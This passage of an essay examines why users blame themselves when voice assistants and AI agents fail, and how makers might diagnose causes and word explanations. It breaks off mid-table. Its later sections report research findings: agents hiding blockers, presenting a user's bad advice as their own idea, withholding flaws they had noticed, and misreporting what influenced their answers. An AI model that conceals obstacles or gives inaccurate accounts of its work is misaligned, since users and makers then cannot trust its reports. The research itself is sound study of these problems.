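The best evidence that an assistant's errors can change how people feel about themselves comes from an experiment by Wenzel and colleagues (2023), *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* They asked 108 regular users of voice technology, half Black and half white, to try out a new voice assistant over Zoom, but the assistant was actually a researcher playing prepared answers. Half the participants got 5 wrong answers out of 14, a rate based on how often commercial systems misrecognise Black speakers. The other half got one wrong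 answer. In the error-prone version, a request for Lionel Richie's "Hello" produced Adele's "Hello", and a request for a 30-second timer produced a 13-second one.

Black participants who heard the error-prone version were more self-conscious, in a less positive mood and lower in self-esteem than those who heard the accurate one. White participants differed little between the two versions, though their self-esteem also seemed to suffer, to a significantly smaller degree.

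Weiner's theory predicts that people's self-esteem falls when they attribute a failure to themselves, and Wenzel and colleagues write that Black participants internalised the errors. But they didn't ask participants what had caused the errors. Their own explanation is that being misunderstood can remind people of stereotypes about how their group speaks. This doesn't require self-blame, since such a reminder may hurt even someone who is sure that the software is at fault. The experiment therefore shows that an assistant's errors can lower some users' self-esteem, but not whether self-blame is the reason.

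The instructions may also have encouraged self-blame. Before the session, the researcher told participants that the team had tested the assistant and that it accurately heard everything they said. By Kelley's rule, if an assistant hears everyone else correctly, the speaker probably caused the misunderstanding. Both groups received the same assurance, so it can't explain the difference between them on its own. Makers who advertise near-perfect understanding give customers much the same reason to blame themselves.

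Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, came closer to recording what people believed. They gave a questionnaire with open questions to 215 speakers of under-represented American dialects in Atlanta, on the Gulf Coast, in Miami Beach and in Tucson. Many participants said that the makers of voice technology hadn't had people like them in mind, yet blamed themselves when it failed. One Navajo speaker said it never occurred to them that something might be wrong with the device: "I'm always like what am I doing wrong." They added that "it's really not your fault". A participant in Atlanta reported feeling "inadequate speaking my own first language". The Navajo speaker was looking for something to do differently, as on the guilt path, while the Atlanta participant's remark is much closer to shame.

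By Kelley's rule, speakers who know that others with the same accent have the same trouble should blame the maker. Some of these participants did, but they still felt that they had failed, which complicates the prediction. Their answers also fit poorly with Weiner's sequence, in which the feeling follows from the perceived cause, because the participants seem to have held two beliefs about the cause at once.

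Liang and Wassink compare their findings with research by Bhattacharyya and Berdahl on women of colour at work. Ambiguous slights, such as being overlooked, led to shame and self-blame, while more obvious ones led to anger at the people responsible. An assistant's reply is similarly ambiguous when it says only that it didn't understand. Wenzel and Kaufman have since studied how assistants should repair such errors, in *Designing for Harm Reduction* (2024), but the Navajo speaker's answer suggests that people can know the system is at fault and still feel at fault themselves.

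### Who tries again

Wenzel and colleagues told their participants not to repeat a request that failed, so their experiment can't show whether self-blame makes people persist. Mavrina, Szczuka and colleagues (2022), in *Alexa, You're Really Stupid*, have data on this from nine German families who had never owned a voice assistant and who used an Amazon smart speaker for five weeks. The researchers used its logs to see what people did after a failure, and the parents filled in questionnaires about why requests had failed.

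The main result seems at first to contradict the guilt path, in which guilt makes people try again. Families who more often attributed failures to the speaker's own shortcomings rephrased their requests less. Mavrina and colleagues conclude that users are more inclined to rephrase when they don't see the breakdown as their fault.

However, the scale behind this result is a poor measure of guilt. It averages six reasons for failure, including speaking too quietly, being ambiguous, activating the device wrongly and having insufficient language skills. Someone who thinks they mumbled has reason to repeat the same words more clearly, but not to change them. Insufficient language skills are closer to a lasting trait, which predicts shame and giving up. The questions also covered mistakes by "the other person", so a parent who thought a seven-year-old had mumbled would score high without blaming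 themselves.

The sample was also small for the analysis, which used five predictors for nine families. A model with that many predictors can fit nine data points closely by chance. The result doesn't refute the guilt path, and using it to support other claims would also be unwise.

The parents also rated blame directly from 1 to 5. They blamed the programmer most (3.40), then the assistant (2.55) and then themselves (2.40). A model that combined these ratings with negative emotions (anger, sadness and desperation) and interest in technology predicted neither how often families gave up on a failed request nor how often they repaired one. With nine families, though, only a very large effect would have shown up. The parents rated all three emotions below 1.6 out of 5, and the questionnaire didn't cover guilt or shame.

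The families usually gave up when an exchange failed. For every 100 requests, they abandoned about 11 failed exchanges and repaired about two. Families who abandoned more exchanges were less satisfied with the assistant, but those who repaired more were not more satisfied.

Liang and Wassink's much larger survey provides a second test. They report that the Gulf Coast participants expressed the most self-blame and were also the most likely to accept the technology's failures and keep using it. The table shows the share of participants in each place who reported each of three reactions from the questionnaire.

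| Place | Self-conscious about their speech | Repeat the request | Stop using the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta (86 people) | 17.4% | 87.2% | 47.7% |
| Gulf Coast (61) | 36.1% | 75.4% | 36.1% |
| Miami Beach (43) | 25.6% | 83.7% | 55.8% |
| Tucson (25) | 44.0% | 84.0% | 80.0% |

The Gulf Coast group had the lowest rate of stopping, when it should have had one of the highest if self-blame generally drove people away. The guilt path doesn't fit well either. It predicts that people will try to put things right, but Gulf Coast participants repeated themselves least and were less likely than those in Miami Beach and Tucson to slow down, speak up or enunciate. They may have stayed because the technology worked better for them. About 48 per cent complained that assistants took their words out of context, compared with 70 per cent in Miami Beach and 76 per cent in Tucson. Atlanta doesn't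 fit that explanation, because only 37 per cent complained of this there, yet more people stopped than on the Gulf Coast.

The comparison is also imprecise because Liang and Wassink judged the level of self-blame from open answers and didn't publish a count. They didn't separate people who blamed their wording from people who blamed themselves more generally, and testing the two paths would require that distinction.

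Across the four places, 178 of the 215 participants said they repeated themselves and 107 said they stopped using the technology, so at least 70 reported both. Many users evidently try again and then leave, so repeating and quitting may be different stages of the same person's experience.

An older finding fits the shame path better. Mavrina and colleagues cite interviews by Luger and Sellen (2016), in which less experienced users tended to blame themselves and feel bad about it, while technically confident users were more tolerant of failures and more persistent. But the confident users were also better at identifying what had gone wrong, so they may have persisted because they had more ideas to try, regardless of how they felt.

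### Failing after trying hard

On the guilt path, another try is a good sign because it shows that the user still has hope. If that try also fails, however, the user may feel more shame. The educational psychologists Martin Covington and Carol Omelich found that students felt more shame when they failed after working hard than when they had made little effort. A student who studied for weeks cannot blame the failure on too little study, so the obvious remaining explanation is a lack of ability.

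This finding can be reconciled with Weiner's theory, which links shame to a perceived lack of ability. Covington and Omelich's students felt ashamed because their effort made a lack of ability more plausible, and Weiner's young baseball player is ashamed for the same reason. But the finding rules out a simple reading of the theory in which effort protects people from shame.

The two sides disagreed more sharply about whether such beliefs predict what people do next. Covington and Omelich had tested Weiner's chain from causal beliefs to later behaviour and failed to confirm it. Weiner replied that research of this kind had methodological errors. In *An empirical examination of Weiner's critique of attribution research*, Covington and Omelich (1984) repeated their study with undergraduates who were unhappy with their midterm results, and extended the gap before the retest from two days to three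 weeks. Weiner's prediction failed again, whichever measures of expectation and behaviour they used, and they concluded that the theory was at fault. But they also found that adding humiliation, guilt and shame to the model helped to explain how beliefs about effort affect feelings after failure.

Weiner warned in 1985 that the links between causes and feelings don't always hold. This is reasonable, since few psychological laws hold for everyone, but it makes the theory harder to refute. It also means that a designer can't infer a particular user's feelings from how that user explains a failure.

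The dispute matters a good deal for a user who has rephrased a request five times. After one failure, "I phrased it badly" is a comfortable explanation, because the user can still try other phrasings. Each failed attempt makes it less believable. By the fifth, the user has to choose between "it can't do this" and "I am no good at this", and someone who thinks the assistant works for everyone else will probably choose the second. The guilt path can therefore lead into the shame path, and the most conscientious users will have tried hardest before reaching it.

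In the logs that Mavrina and colleagues collected, for example, a man asked the assistant to list the member states of the WHO, and it said that it knew nothing about that. When he asked what the WHO was, it described Browser Helper Objects, a component of an old web browser. He tried the full name but got it wrong, saying "World Human Organisation", and the assistant told him about a vehicle association. His eighth request had the right name, and the assistant transcribed it correctly but still replied that it didn't know. He gave up after the ninth.

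He had made one real mistake, but according to the logs, the assistant had also misheard several of his requests, including the first, and he couldn't tell this from its replies. The study doesn't record what he felt or whom he blamed, but his own mistake was the only cause he could have noticed, and correcting it didn't help.

### Does self-blame protect trust in the assistant?

Trust here means the user's expectation that the assistant will perform well. In theory, self-blame should protect that trust. If the user's careless typing fully explains a wrong booking, the user has no reason to expect less of the assistant.

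The main evidence comes from Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023), in *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*. They interviewed 12 people about their voice assistants' failures, collected 199 descriptions of failures from another 107 users, and sorted these descriptions into 12 kinds. They then showed 268 regular users one example of each kind and asked them to imagine that an assistant they had used before made the mistake. For each example, participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that the assistant was generally capable of responding accurately (ability), that its design was meant to satisfy users' commands (benevolence) and that it would not harm users (integrity).

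| Kind of failure | Example | Ability | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Asked how old the fighter Johnny Walker is, it gives the founding date of the whisky company | 62.6 | 67.9 |
| Spurious trigger | It interrupts a work call that nobody asked it to join | 57.9 | 64.2 |
| Delayed trigger | It takes so long to show a route that the driver asks again | 49.3 | 55.6 |
| Noisy channel | It can't make out a question over children and a barking dog | 49.2 | 57.9 |
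| Truncation | It multiplies three numbers out of four | 48.7 | 58.1 |
| No understanding | It doesn't recognise a routine that worked before | 45.3 | 52.5 |
| Incorrect action | It gives the wrong closing time for a restaurant | 44.0 | 54.3 |
| No action | It seems to be thinking, then switches off its lights | 43.2 | 50.7 |
| Misunderstanding | Asked for the theme from *Halloween*, it plays scary noises | 42.4 | 52.9 |
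| Transcription | It takes Murrieta, California, for Marietta, Georgia | 42.3 | 51.0 |
| Missed trigger | It ignores a request to set a timer | 41.2 | 47.1 |
| Overcapture | It keeps listening long after a request to turn off the lights | 38.5 | 47.0 |

Users rated the assistant highest after failures due to ambiguity. Their ratings of its ability were nearly 19 points higher than after incorrect actions and 24 points higher than after overcapture. Baughan and colleagues write that users tended to blame themselves for failures due to ambiguity. These findings suggest that self-blame protects trust, because people who see that their own words allowed two readings blame those words and think no less of the assistant. The wrong-week booking is a failure of this kind.

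But the survey had no question about whom participants blamed, so it can't show that those who blamed themselves gave the higher ratings. The interviews add little support. The one interviewee quoted on an ambiguous request had asked for directions to a Pizza Hut and kept getting a branch in another city. This person was "a bit baffled", asked a couple more times and then looked it up by hand, without mentioning any fault of their own.

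The high ratings also have other possible explanations. An assistant that gives the founding date of a whisky company has recognized the question, interpreted it in one sensible way and found a fact that answers it, which is fairly good evidence of ability, whoever is to blame for the mix-up. Ratings may also depend on how much a failure disrupts the user. The second-highest ratings followed spurious triggers, where the assistant activates without being called. Users can hardly blame their phrasing when they haven't asked for anything, and Baughan and colleagues suggest that people forgive these failures because they don't get in the way of a task. Overcapture, which wastes the user's time, received the lowest ratings.

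The participants also only read about the failures, so they did not face consequences such as missing a dinner. The descriptions told them what the user had meant, so they could see both readings of an ambiguous request. The survey did not measure trust before the failure, so it can show that trust is higher after some failures than after others, but not how much each failure reduced it.

The experiment by Wenzel and colleagues is a reason for caution about assuming that self-blame protects trust. Black participants who heard the error-prone assistant had lower self-esteem than those who heard the accurate one, and they also rated the assistant lower (4.46 against 5.30). If they did blame themselves, this didn't keep their ratings of the assistant from falling. White participants, whose self-esteem suffered less, rated the two versions about the same. Most of the errors were plain failures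 to understand, though, so self-blame might still protect trust when a request is ambiguous.

If self-blame does protect people's trust in an assistant, it will affect what they let the assistant do. Baughan and colleagues also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they would trust it to play a song (3.29 on average), text a colleague (2.34) and transfer money (1.56). Of the three ratings, ability was the most closely related to these answers for every task. A user who takes the blame for the assistant's mistakes might therefore give it riskier work than its record justifies, so it matters how people update their trust after a failure.

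Reliance is what the user does with the assistant's output, such as accepting, checking or rejecting it, and is distinct from trust. The people Baughan and colleagues interviewed often stopped using the assistant for the task that had failed, kept it for easier ones such as playing music, and went back to the original task later. One who had trouble with names in the contact list said they would place the next couple of calls by hand and then try the assistant again. Another spelled out a band's name letter by letter, went on using the assistant for music and was wary only of certain artists. Neither seems to have needed guilt to persist, since the assistant was useful and they had found a way round the problem.

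The difference between trust and reliance matters most for users on the shame path. Someone who thinks "it works for everyone else, I am just no good at this" could rate the assistant highly for its ability to respond accurately and still never use it again. A maker who looked only at trust ratings would count this user as satisfied.

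## Finding the actual cause before explaining it

Users who have given up on assistants because they think they're no good at using them may be wrong about what caused the failures. An explanation of a failure can correct that belief only if it identifies the right cause, and one that identifies the wrong cause can reinforce it. If an assistant mishears a request and then advises the user to be more specific, it gives the user a false reason to blame themselves.

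Someone standing outside a restaurant can't see how the software interpreted their message, but its maker can check the records. To diagnose the failure, the maker first finds the stage at which the task went wrong, then works out which changes would have made it succeed.

### The stage that failed

Baughan and colleagues sorted their 12 kinds of failure into four stages: attention, perception, understanding and response. They adapted the scheme from Hong and colleagues, whose version goes back to Herbert Clark's account of how people in conversation make sure they understand each other. Baughan's team checked each failure against the stages in order and stopped at the first that fitted. The table presents their scheme as questions, with answers for the wrong-week booking.

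| Stage | Question | Kinds of failure | The booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Did the assistant start listening when the user called it, and only then? | Missed, spurious and delayed triggers | Yes, it acted on the typed request |
| Perception | Did it capture the user's words correctly and completely? | Noisy channel, overcapture, truncation, transcription | Yes, the text arrived intact |
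| Understanding | Did it connect those words with what the user meant? | Ambiguity, misunderstanding, no understanding | No, it settled on the other Friday |
| Response | Did it then act correctly on what it had understood? | No action, incorrect action | Yes, it booked the date it had settled on |

The order matters because a failure in an early step can look like a failure in a later one. When an assistant hears "Murrieta" as "Marietta", the user gets the wrong temperature, which looks like a bad answer. But the assistant may have reported the weather in Marietta correctly, in which case improving its weather data wouldn't fix the problem.

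Sorting failures by cause is difficult with only a user's description. Two of the researchers coded 101 reported failures and agreed on 70 per cent of them in their final session, and some users had put the failures they reported in the wrong category. An assistant's maker can sort failures more accurately by comparing the recording with the transcript. The logs for the man who asked nine times about the WHO show errors at more than one stage, so advising him to check the organisation's name would not have been enough.

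Knowing the stage at which a failure occurred isn't enough to tell who or what caused it. The booking failed at the understanding stage, which includes both the user's phrase and the assistant's guess at its meaning.

### What would have had to be different

We can separate the two by changing one thing at a time and asking whether the booking would still have gone wrong. If the user wrote on Monday the 7th, for example, "next Friday" could mean the 11th or the 18th.

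| What could have been different | Right booking? | What the change would have required |
|---|---|---|
| The user typed "Friday the 11th" | Yes | The user had to notice that the phrase has two meanings |
| The assistant asked which Friday | Yes | The maker had to make it ask when a phrase fits two dates |
| The assistant assumed the 11th | Yes, for this user | Luck, since other users mean the 18th |
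| The assistant showed the date before booking | Yes, if the user read it | The maker had to add a line, and the user had to look at it |
| English used "next Friday" in only one way | Yes | Nobody could have arranged it |
| The connection was faster | No | Nothing relevant |

The error depended on both the ambiguous phrase in the request and the assistant's failure to ask about it. Either a date in the request or a question from the assistant would have prevented the error entirely, so it makes little sense to call each one half of the cause. An explanation that mentions only the phrase is true but incomplete.

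Who caused a failure and who could most easily have prevented it are different questions. The user and the assistant both contributed to the wrong booking, but the assistant's side could have prevented it far more easily. The user would have had to notice a meaning that never came to mind. The maker can know in advance that the phrase fits two dates, and one change to the software protects everybody who types it. Asking users which date they mean does take up their time, and many of them would have had the right booking anyway. But if answering takes ten seconds and a wrong booking wastes two hours, asking saves time overall as long as the assistant would otherwise guess wrong more than once in 720 bookings.

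Sometimes the user causes an error that the assistant's maker is best placed to prevent. Suppose the user means the 11th but types "the 18th". The user alone caused that error, because the assistant did exactly what the request said. But if the assistant can read the user's calendar, and the calendar shows dinner with the friend on the 11th, a quick check would catch the slip. Telling people never to mistype wouldn't prevent it. An honest explanation still has to attribute the error to the user.

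*DeFA* (2026) presents a method for diagnosing failed agents that uses a similar pair of tests. For each suspect step, a language model judges whether a correct alternative was feasible at that point and whether the task would have succeeded if it had continued from the corrected step. A step counts as a cause if correcting it would have changed the outcome, and the feasibility test helps determine whether anyone could have prevented the error.

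### Agents that act in many steps

Some tasks take an agent dozens or even hundreds of steps. A traditional program usually stops with an error message where it fails, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently, so people may not notice a wrong decision at step 7 until much later. Researchers call the search for that decision failure attribution. They usually look for the decisive error, which *DCFA* (2026) defines as the earliest mistake whose correction could reverse the failure.

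*DeFA* gives an example in which one agent fetches a table of film rankings at step 12, a second agent uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and the system outputs a wrong count at step 19. The decisive error is the comparison at step 16, but the user sees only the count.

Much of this research builds on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Its creators labelled each log with the agent responsible and the decisive step. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) reports that the creators' best method found the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases but the right step in only 14.2 per cent.

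In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested whether language models hold more information about the failing step than their answers reveal. They gave Who&When transcripts to seven small open models. At the end of every step, they recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on those numbers.

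The probe gives each step the score *w·x + b*, where *x* stands for the rescaled activations. Training on transcripts with known errors sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that failing steps score high. In a new transcript, the highest-scoring step is the probe's answer. The table shows how often each method found the right step. The ranges run from the worst model to the best, and the figures for guessing are rough estimates from the average transcript length.

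| Method | Short transcripts (average 9 steps) | Long transcripts (average 29 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | about 11% | about 3% |
| Asking a small model, with the best of three prompting methods | 11–24% | 4–18% |
| Probing the same small models | 37–48% | 18–29% |
| Asking five larger commercial models | 43–52% | 25–39% |

The probe beat the best prompting method for every small model on both sets. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about the error that doesn't appear in their answers. When the researchers strengthened the link between the parts of each model that seemed to locate the error and the parts that produced the answer, the answers improved, which supports the same conclusion. In most cases, the answers still did worse than the probe.

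The comparison somewhat favours the probe, though. The probe was trained on labelled failures and the prompted models were not, so part of its advantage may come from patterns in the benchmark, such as where errors tend to fall. The long set is also small. Every percentage reported for it is a multiple of one twenty-eighth, which suggests 28 test transcripts, so a single transcript moves a score by 3.6 points. The researchers also didn't probe the commercial models, which did at least as well with prompting alone as many of the small models did with a probe.

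For someone writing failure explanations, the absolute numbers matter more than the gap. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result on the long transcripts, finding the failing step in 39 per cent of them, so an explanation that confidently named the step would be wrong more often than right. Stronger models have come out since, but an assistant's maker would have to measure their accuracy before relying on them. Broader claims are safer, since Claude Opus 5 found the responsible agent in 82 per cent of the long transcripts but the step in only 36 per cent. A maker with similar results could say that a search went wrong, but not which one.

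Better procedures help but don't solve the problem. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that a structured analysis raised step accuracy on another dataset from 2–4 per cent to 28–31 per cent. Some of the remaining error may come from the labels, since *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that the decisive step is often ambiguous and can take an expert to identify.

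These methods also can't identify the user's input as the cause of a failure, which matters for self-blame. As Zheng and colleagues define the task, every candidate step is something an agent produced. In the booking case, the method could point to the step where the agent turned "next Friday" into the 18th, but never to the user's wording. That suits an engineer looking for something to repair, but a failure explanation based on these methods would clear the user even when the user had typed the wrong date.

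### Replaying a failure with one thing changed

Running the task again tests the cause of a failure more directly than reading the transcript does. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reruns tasks for a food-delivery company's customer-service agent. The system first establishes that a failure occurred, since a customer's low rating or request for a human is not enough evidence on its own. One model analyses the conversation and a separate reviewer challenges the analysis, and neither sees earlier quality scores.

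For each confirmed failure, the system gathers the full record. Where possible, it replays the conversation, changing the model, the written instructions and the tools one at a time. If the error disappears when only the tools change, the tools are the likely cause. If the replay can't isolate a cause, the system labels the failure as having several causes or an unknown cause.

Users applying Kelley's rule, by contrast, have only the comparisons they happen to come across. Jiang and colleagues warn engineers against the similar shortcut of assuming that a change to the instructions caused a failure because it came just before. Engineers can test that assumption with a replay.

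The agent's rate of confirmed failures fell from 6.42 to 1.97 per cent over five rounds of improvement. Those rounds also included retraining the model, so we can't tell from the drop how many of the diagnoses were right.

The system's list of possible causes covers the model, its instructions, its tools and connecting software, the infrastructure, and the inspection process itself. Like the Who&When methods, it has no place for the customer's request. A maker who wants to know whether users are right to blame themselves should add it, and the booking shows how:

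| Replay | Result if the diagnosis is right |
|---|---|
| The original request, nothing changed | Books the 18th |
| The same request with a date in place of "next Friday" | Books the 11th |
| The original request, with an instruction to ask about ambiguous dates | Asks which Friday |
| The original request, with the calendar connection restored or removed | Books the 18th |

Each version needs several runs because a language model can answer the same request differently, so a single success might be luck. If both the date and the instruction reliably fix the booking, the correct label is "several causes".

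Jiang and colleagues also require that the corrective guidance a model learns from rely only on information available at the moment of the decision. Users deserve to be judged by the same standard. Replaying the request with a date added shows that the wording mattered, but not that the user should have seen the problem on Monday.

### Asking the assistant what went wrong

Replaying a failure takes work, whereas an assistant will fluently explain its own failure in seconds. Several studies from 2026 show why a maker should check that explanation before passing it on.

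Arslan built a simulated supply chain in which six agents each completed a step and filed a report. A defect entered at one of the first five steps, and another model, acting as auditor, had to identify which one. In one version of the chain, no agent named the true origin in 59.5 per cent of the runs the auditor judged. The auditor found the origin in 4.1 per cent of those runs when it read the agents' reports, which is worse than guessing, and in 60.3 per cent when it read the raw documents.

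Most of the damage came from one line in the reports, where an agent named the step it suspected. When Arslan deleted only that line, accuracy in those runs rose to 45.2 per cent. However, when an agent had named the right step, deleting the line lowered accuracy from 70.5 to 55.7 per cent. An agent's opinion about the cause is useful if the agent is usually right, but it can't replace the records.

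Models also have trouble reporting what influenced a single answer. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, asked eleven frontier models factual questions along with a user's suggested answer, and told them to end by naming any information they had relied on. To test whether the suggestion mattered, the researchers removed it and asked each question four more times. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had first given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four repeats.

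Nine of the eleven models acknowledged an influential suggestion in only 1 to 31 per cent of cases. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 did so in 71 and 55 per cent of cases, but they also credited the suggestion in 65 and 23 per cent of cases where it had made no difference. Zhou and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy on the two kinds of case, so random answers would score 0.50. The eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66.

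Training can improve this. When the researchers taught four smaller open models with examples labelled by the removal test, their scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.90. A model trained only to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning, the working that it writes before its answer, scored 0.74 there but 0.50 in the answer itself, which is the part a user would normally read. These were mostly trivia questions and not failed errands, but if an assistant can't report whether a user's suggestion changed its answer, its account of whether a user's phrasing caused a booking to go wrong is also doubtful.

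Agents can also make it unclear whose idea a mistake was. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added plausible but wrong advice to tasks from six benchmarks, and the success rates of five models fell by as much as 46.7 per cent. On software bugs, agents presented the bad advice in the first person as their own idea more than twice as often as in runs without the advice, where any match was accidental. In one case, the user had suggested changing a function called "stack", and the agent wrote that its "gut feeling" was that the problem was there.

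An explanation built on that text would present the user's mistake as the agent's. This might spare the user's feelings, but it would hide something the user could change, so the user would probably offer the same advice next time. Wu and colleagues found a related problem in simulated customer service, where users asked for things that would not help them. In their private reasoning, three Gemini models usually identified the flaw in the request, but in 23 to 34 per cent of those conversations they never told the user.

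An account can also mislead by leaving something out, such as an obstacle that blocked the agent's work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has a separate section on "Blocker Deception."

Such omissions could easily lead users to blame themselves. Suppose an assistant can't open the user's calendar, guesses the date and reports only that it has made the booking. When the date turns out to be wrong, the user doesn't know that the assistant couldn't open the calendar, so the only possible cause they can see is how they worded the request. The failed connection would appear in the maker's logs, so an explanation should draw on those and treat the assistant's account as a lead to check.

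### The cost of a false alarm

A maker can also explain a failure that never happened. In *My Bad! Repairing Intelligent Voice Assistant Errors Improves Interaction*, Cuadra, Li and colleagues (2021) measured the drawbacks of doing this. They had 101 students ask an Amazon smart speaker for directions, a message, a reminder and relaxing music. The students were divided among four conditions, according to whether the assistant made mistakes, such as playing heavy metal, and whether it attempted a repair by asking, "You don't seem pleased. Did I get that wrong?"

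Repair after a real mistake made students feel more successful, by 2.30 standard deviations. When there had been no mistake, the same kind of repair made them feel less successful, by 0.89 standard deviations, and made the assistant seem more anxious. Even after repair, students whose assistant had made mistakes felt less successful than those whose assistant had made none.

Taken at face value, these figures imply that a repair helps on average when *p*, the chance that an error really occurred, is above about 28 per cent (2.30*p* > 0.89(1 − *p*)). This is only a rough guide, because the two effects aren't measured in exactly the same unit and the calculation leaves out how anxious the assistant seemed.

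An error detector's usefulness depends on how often the assistant errs. A detector might flag 80 per cent of errors and raise a false alarm after 10 per cent of correct results. If the assistant gets one request in ten wrong, 47 per cent of the alarms are real, and acting on them is worthwhile. If it gets one in fifty wrong, only 14 per cent are real, and the same detector does more harm than good. Cuadra and colleagues didn't face this problem because they decided in advance when the assistant would err.

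Of the 30 students who received needless repairs, eight also came to believe in the imaginary errors, saying afterwards that the assistant had made mistakes and repaired them. Automated auditors can make the same mistake. In Arslan's experiment, the auditor never accused anyone in nearly 8,000 faultless runs where every agent stayed silent. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34 per cent of faultless runs with one version of the chain and 63 per cent with the other. A maker should therefore confirm that something went wrong before looking for whoever caused it.

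### When the cause stays unknown

Sometimes the cause can't be determined because the log is missing or the replay gives a different result each time. In the system built by Jiang and colleagues, the "unknown" label is a signal to engineers not to retrain a model on a guess. A user needs more than that, because if the assistant says only "something went wrong", the user may blame the first cause that comes to mind, which is often their own wording.

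The evidence on self-blame suggests what to include, although it doesn't come from tests of such a message. The explanation should give the outcome, the facts known from the record and any causes the maker has ruled out, and state plainly that the cause is unknown. For the booking, it might say that the request arrived as typed, that the assistant booked the 18th, that the calendar connection was working, and that the maker can't tell why the assistant chose that date. It should also offer a next step that works whatever the cause was, such as showing the full date for approval before booking again.

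A message that says the cause is unknown shouldn't advise the user to rephrase unless a replay has shown that rephrasing helps, because the advice implies that the wording was at fault. If the assistant automatically takes the blame, that is also a guess, and some users will believe it. Nor should the maker use "unknown" to politely avoid an awkward answer. If the maker has established that the ambiguous phrase and the missing question were both necessary for the failure, the cause is known, and the explanation should name both.

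## Wording the explanation

"Your request was ambiguous" and "I should have asked which Friday you meant" are both true of the wrong-week booking. Only the first gives the user a reason for self-blame, so a designer who has found the right cause can still explain it badly. The designer has to decide whose fault to name, whether to present the cause as lasting, and what to suggest the user do next. These choices roughly match locus, stability and controllability in Weiner's theory. Weiner also studied how people choose the causes they give each other.

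### Excuses and retraining

According to Weiner, people pick excuses for their effect on the listener. Someone who skips a friend's dinner to watch television will tend to say the car had a flat tyre. The speaker couldn't have controlled a flat tyre, so the friend has less reason to be angry and may even feel pity. People also protect the listener's self-esteem by choosing causes outside the listener. Someone turning down a date is likely to claim to be ill rather than criticise the other person's personality. Children as young as five understand both tactics.

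A designer can use either tactic, but the two sometimes conflict. "A storm took our servers down" works like the flat tyre, protecting the maker from anger. "I misheard you" works like the claim to be ill, protecting the user's self-esteem. "Your request was unclear" also protects the maker, but it hurts the user's self-esteem by blaming them.

Attributional retraining uses the same links to help people persist. Many participants in the programmes Weiner reviewed had blamed their failures on low ability. The experimenters often simply told them that they hadn't tried hard enough, or that success depended on finding the right strategy. Participants who came to blame a lack of effort, a poor strategy or a temporary obstacle outside themselves persisted longer after failing.

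Weiner thinks these programmes may work in different ways. Someone who blames low effort instead of low ability should feel guilt instead of shame, while someone who blames an outside obstacle should think better of themselves. The researchers concentrated on whether people expected to succeed, so their results don't show how much these feelings mattered.

The most useful lesson for a designer is that a sentence or two can change which cause people accept. A user who suspects that they are bad with technology might likewise accept, if told, that the assistant handles dates poorly. The effort message suits users less well than pupils, because a pupil who studies harder will usually learn something even if they fail again, but a user gains nothing by repeating a command that the assistant can't process. Covington and Omelich found that failure is more shameful after hard work, which suggests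 that encouraging this user to keep trying could even do harm.

It is also unclear how well excuses work for machines. In *When robots appear to have a mind*, van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019) applied another of Weiner's theories to people watching small humanoid robots fail. When a failure seemed to come from a lack of effort rather than ability, the observers attributed more agency to the robot and, to a lesser extent, more responsibility. However, their feelings and behaviour towards the robot differed from those people show towards other people. A designer therefore can't assume that citing an uncontrollable cause will soothe a user as it would soothe a friend.

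Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz go further in *Beyond bullshit* and doubt that chatbots can apologise at all. Chatbots produce sentences in the form of an apology because people write such sentences, but they may not be the kind of agent whose remorse could mean anything. If that is right, it matters more for the word "sorry" than for the rest of the message, because a user can learn that the assistant misheard a name whether or not it feels remorse.

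### Whose fault to name

People dislike machines that blame them. *Critic, compatriot, or chump?* (Groom, Chen and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment in which participants taught a robot their personal preferences. The robot performed poorly and then blamed the participant, the team or itself. Participants reacted strongly against the robot that blamed them, and they preferred the one that blamed itself to the other two. An assistant that says "We got that wrong" still gives the user part of the blame, though the wording may sound like a tactful compromise.

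People may mind such blame only when it is unfair. Van der Hoorn, Neerincx and de Graaf (2021) tested this in *I think you are doing a bad job!* by having 60 students each team up with a humanoid robot to count objects in pictures. An experimenter secretly controlled the robot. Every team came sixth, and the results screen showed that either the student or the robot had done worse. The robot then said "I think I am doing a bad job" or "I think you are doing a bad job", and the students could see from the screen whether it was right.

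The students found the robot friendlier and more trustworthy when it blamed itself, and were more willing to work with it again. Whether it assigned blame correctly made no significant difference to these ratings. If anything, it seemed friendliest when it wrongly blamed itself, though this result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). Almost all the students whom the robot blamed were indignant, including those who had done worse.

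These results are weak evidence for having an assistant take the blame for everything. The students had no use for the truth, since the next round was a different game and the robot's verdict couldn't help them do better in it. The most they could win was a ten-euro gift card, by lottery. Someone who needs to book another table has more reason to care what went wrong. Van der Hoorn and colleagues also suspect that some students found the wrong verdicts funny. With 15 students in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect of honesty.

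Mahmood, Fung and colleagues (2022), in *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, tested what an assistant might say after a mistake much like the wrong-week booking. Each of their 37 participants shopped online with five simulated assistants. Every assistant once confused two items with the same name, such as a hair bow and an archery bow, and found the right one on the second try. Four of the five then apologised. The table shows how far participants agreed that the assistant had acknowledged the mistake as its own, and how likeable they found the assistant, both on scales from 1 to 5.

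| The assistant's account of the mistake | Tone | Acknowledged the mistake | Likeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| It confused two items with the same name and sometimes has trouble with such words | Serious | 4.57 | 4.26 |
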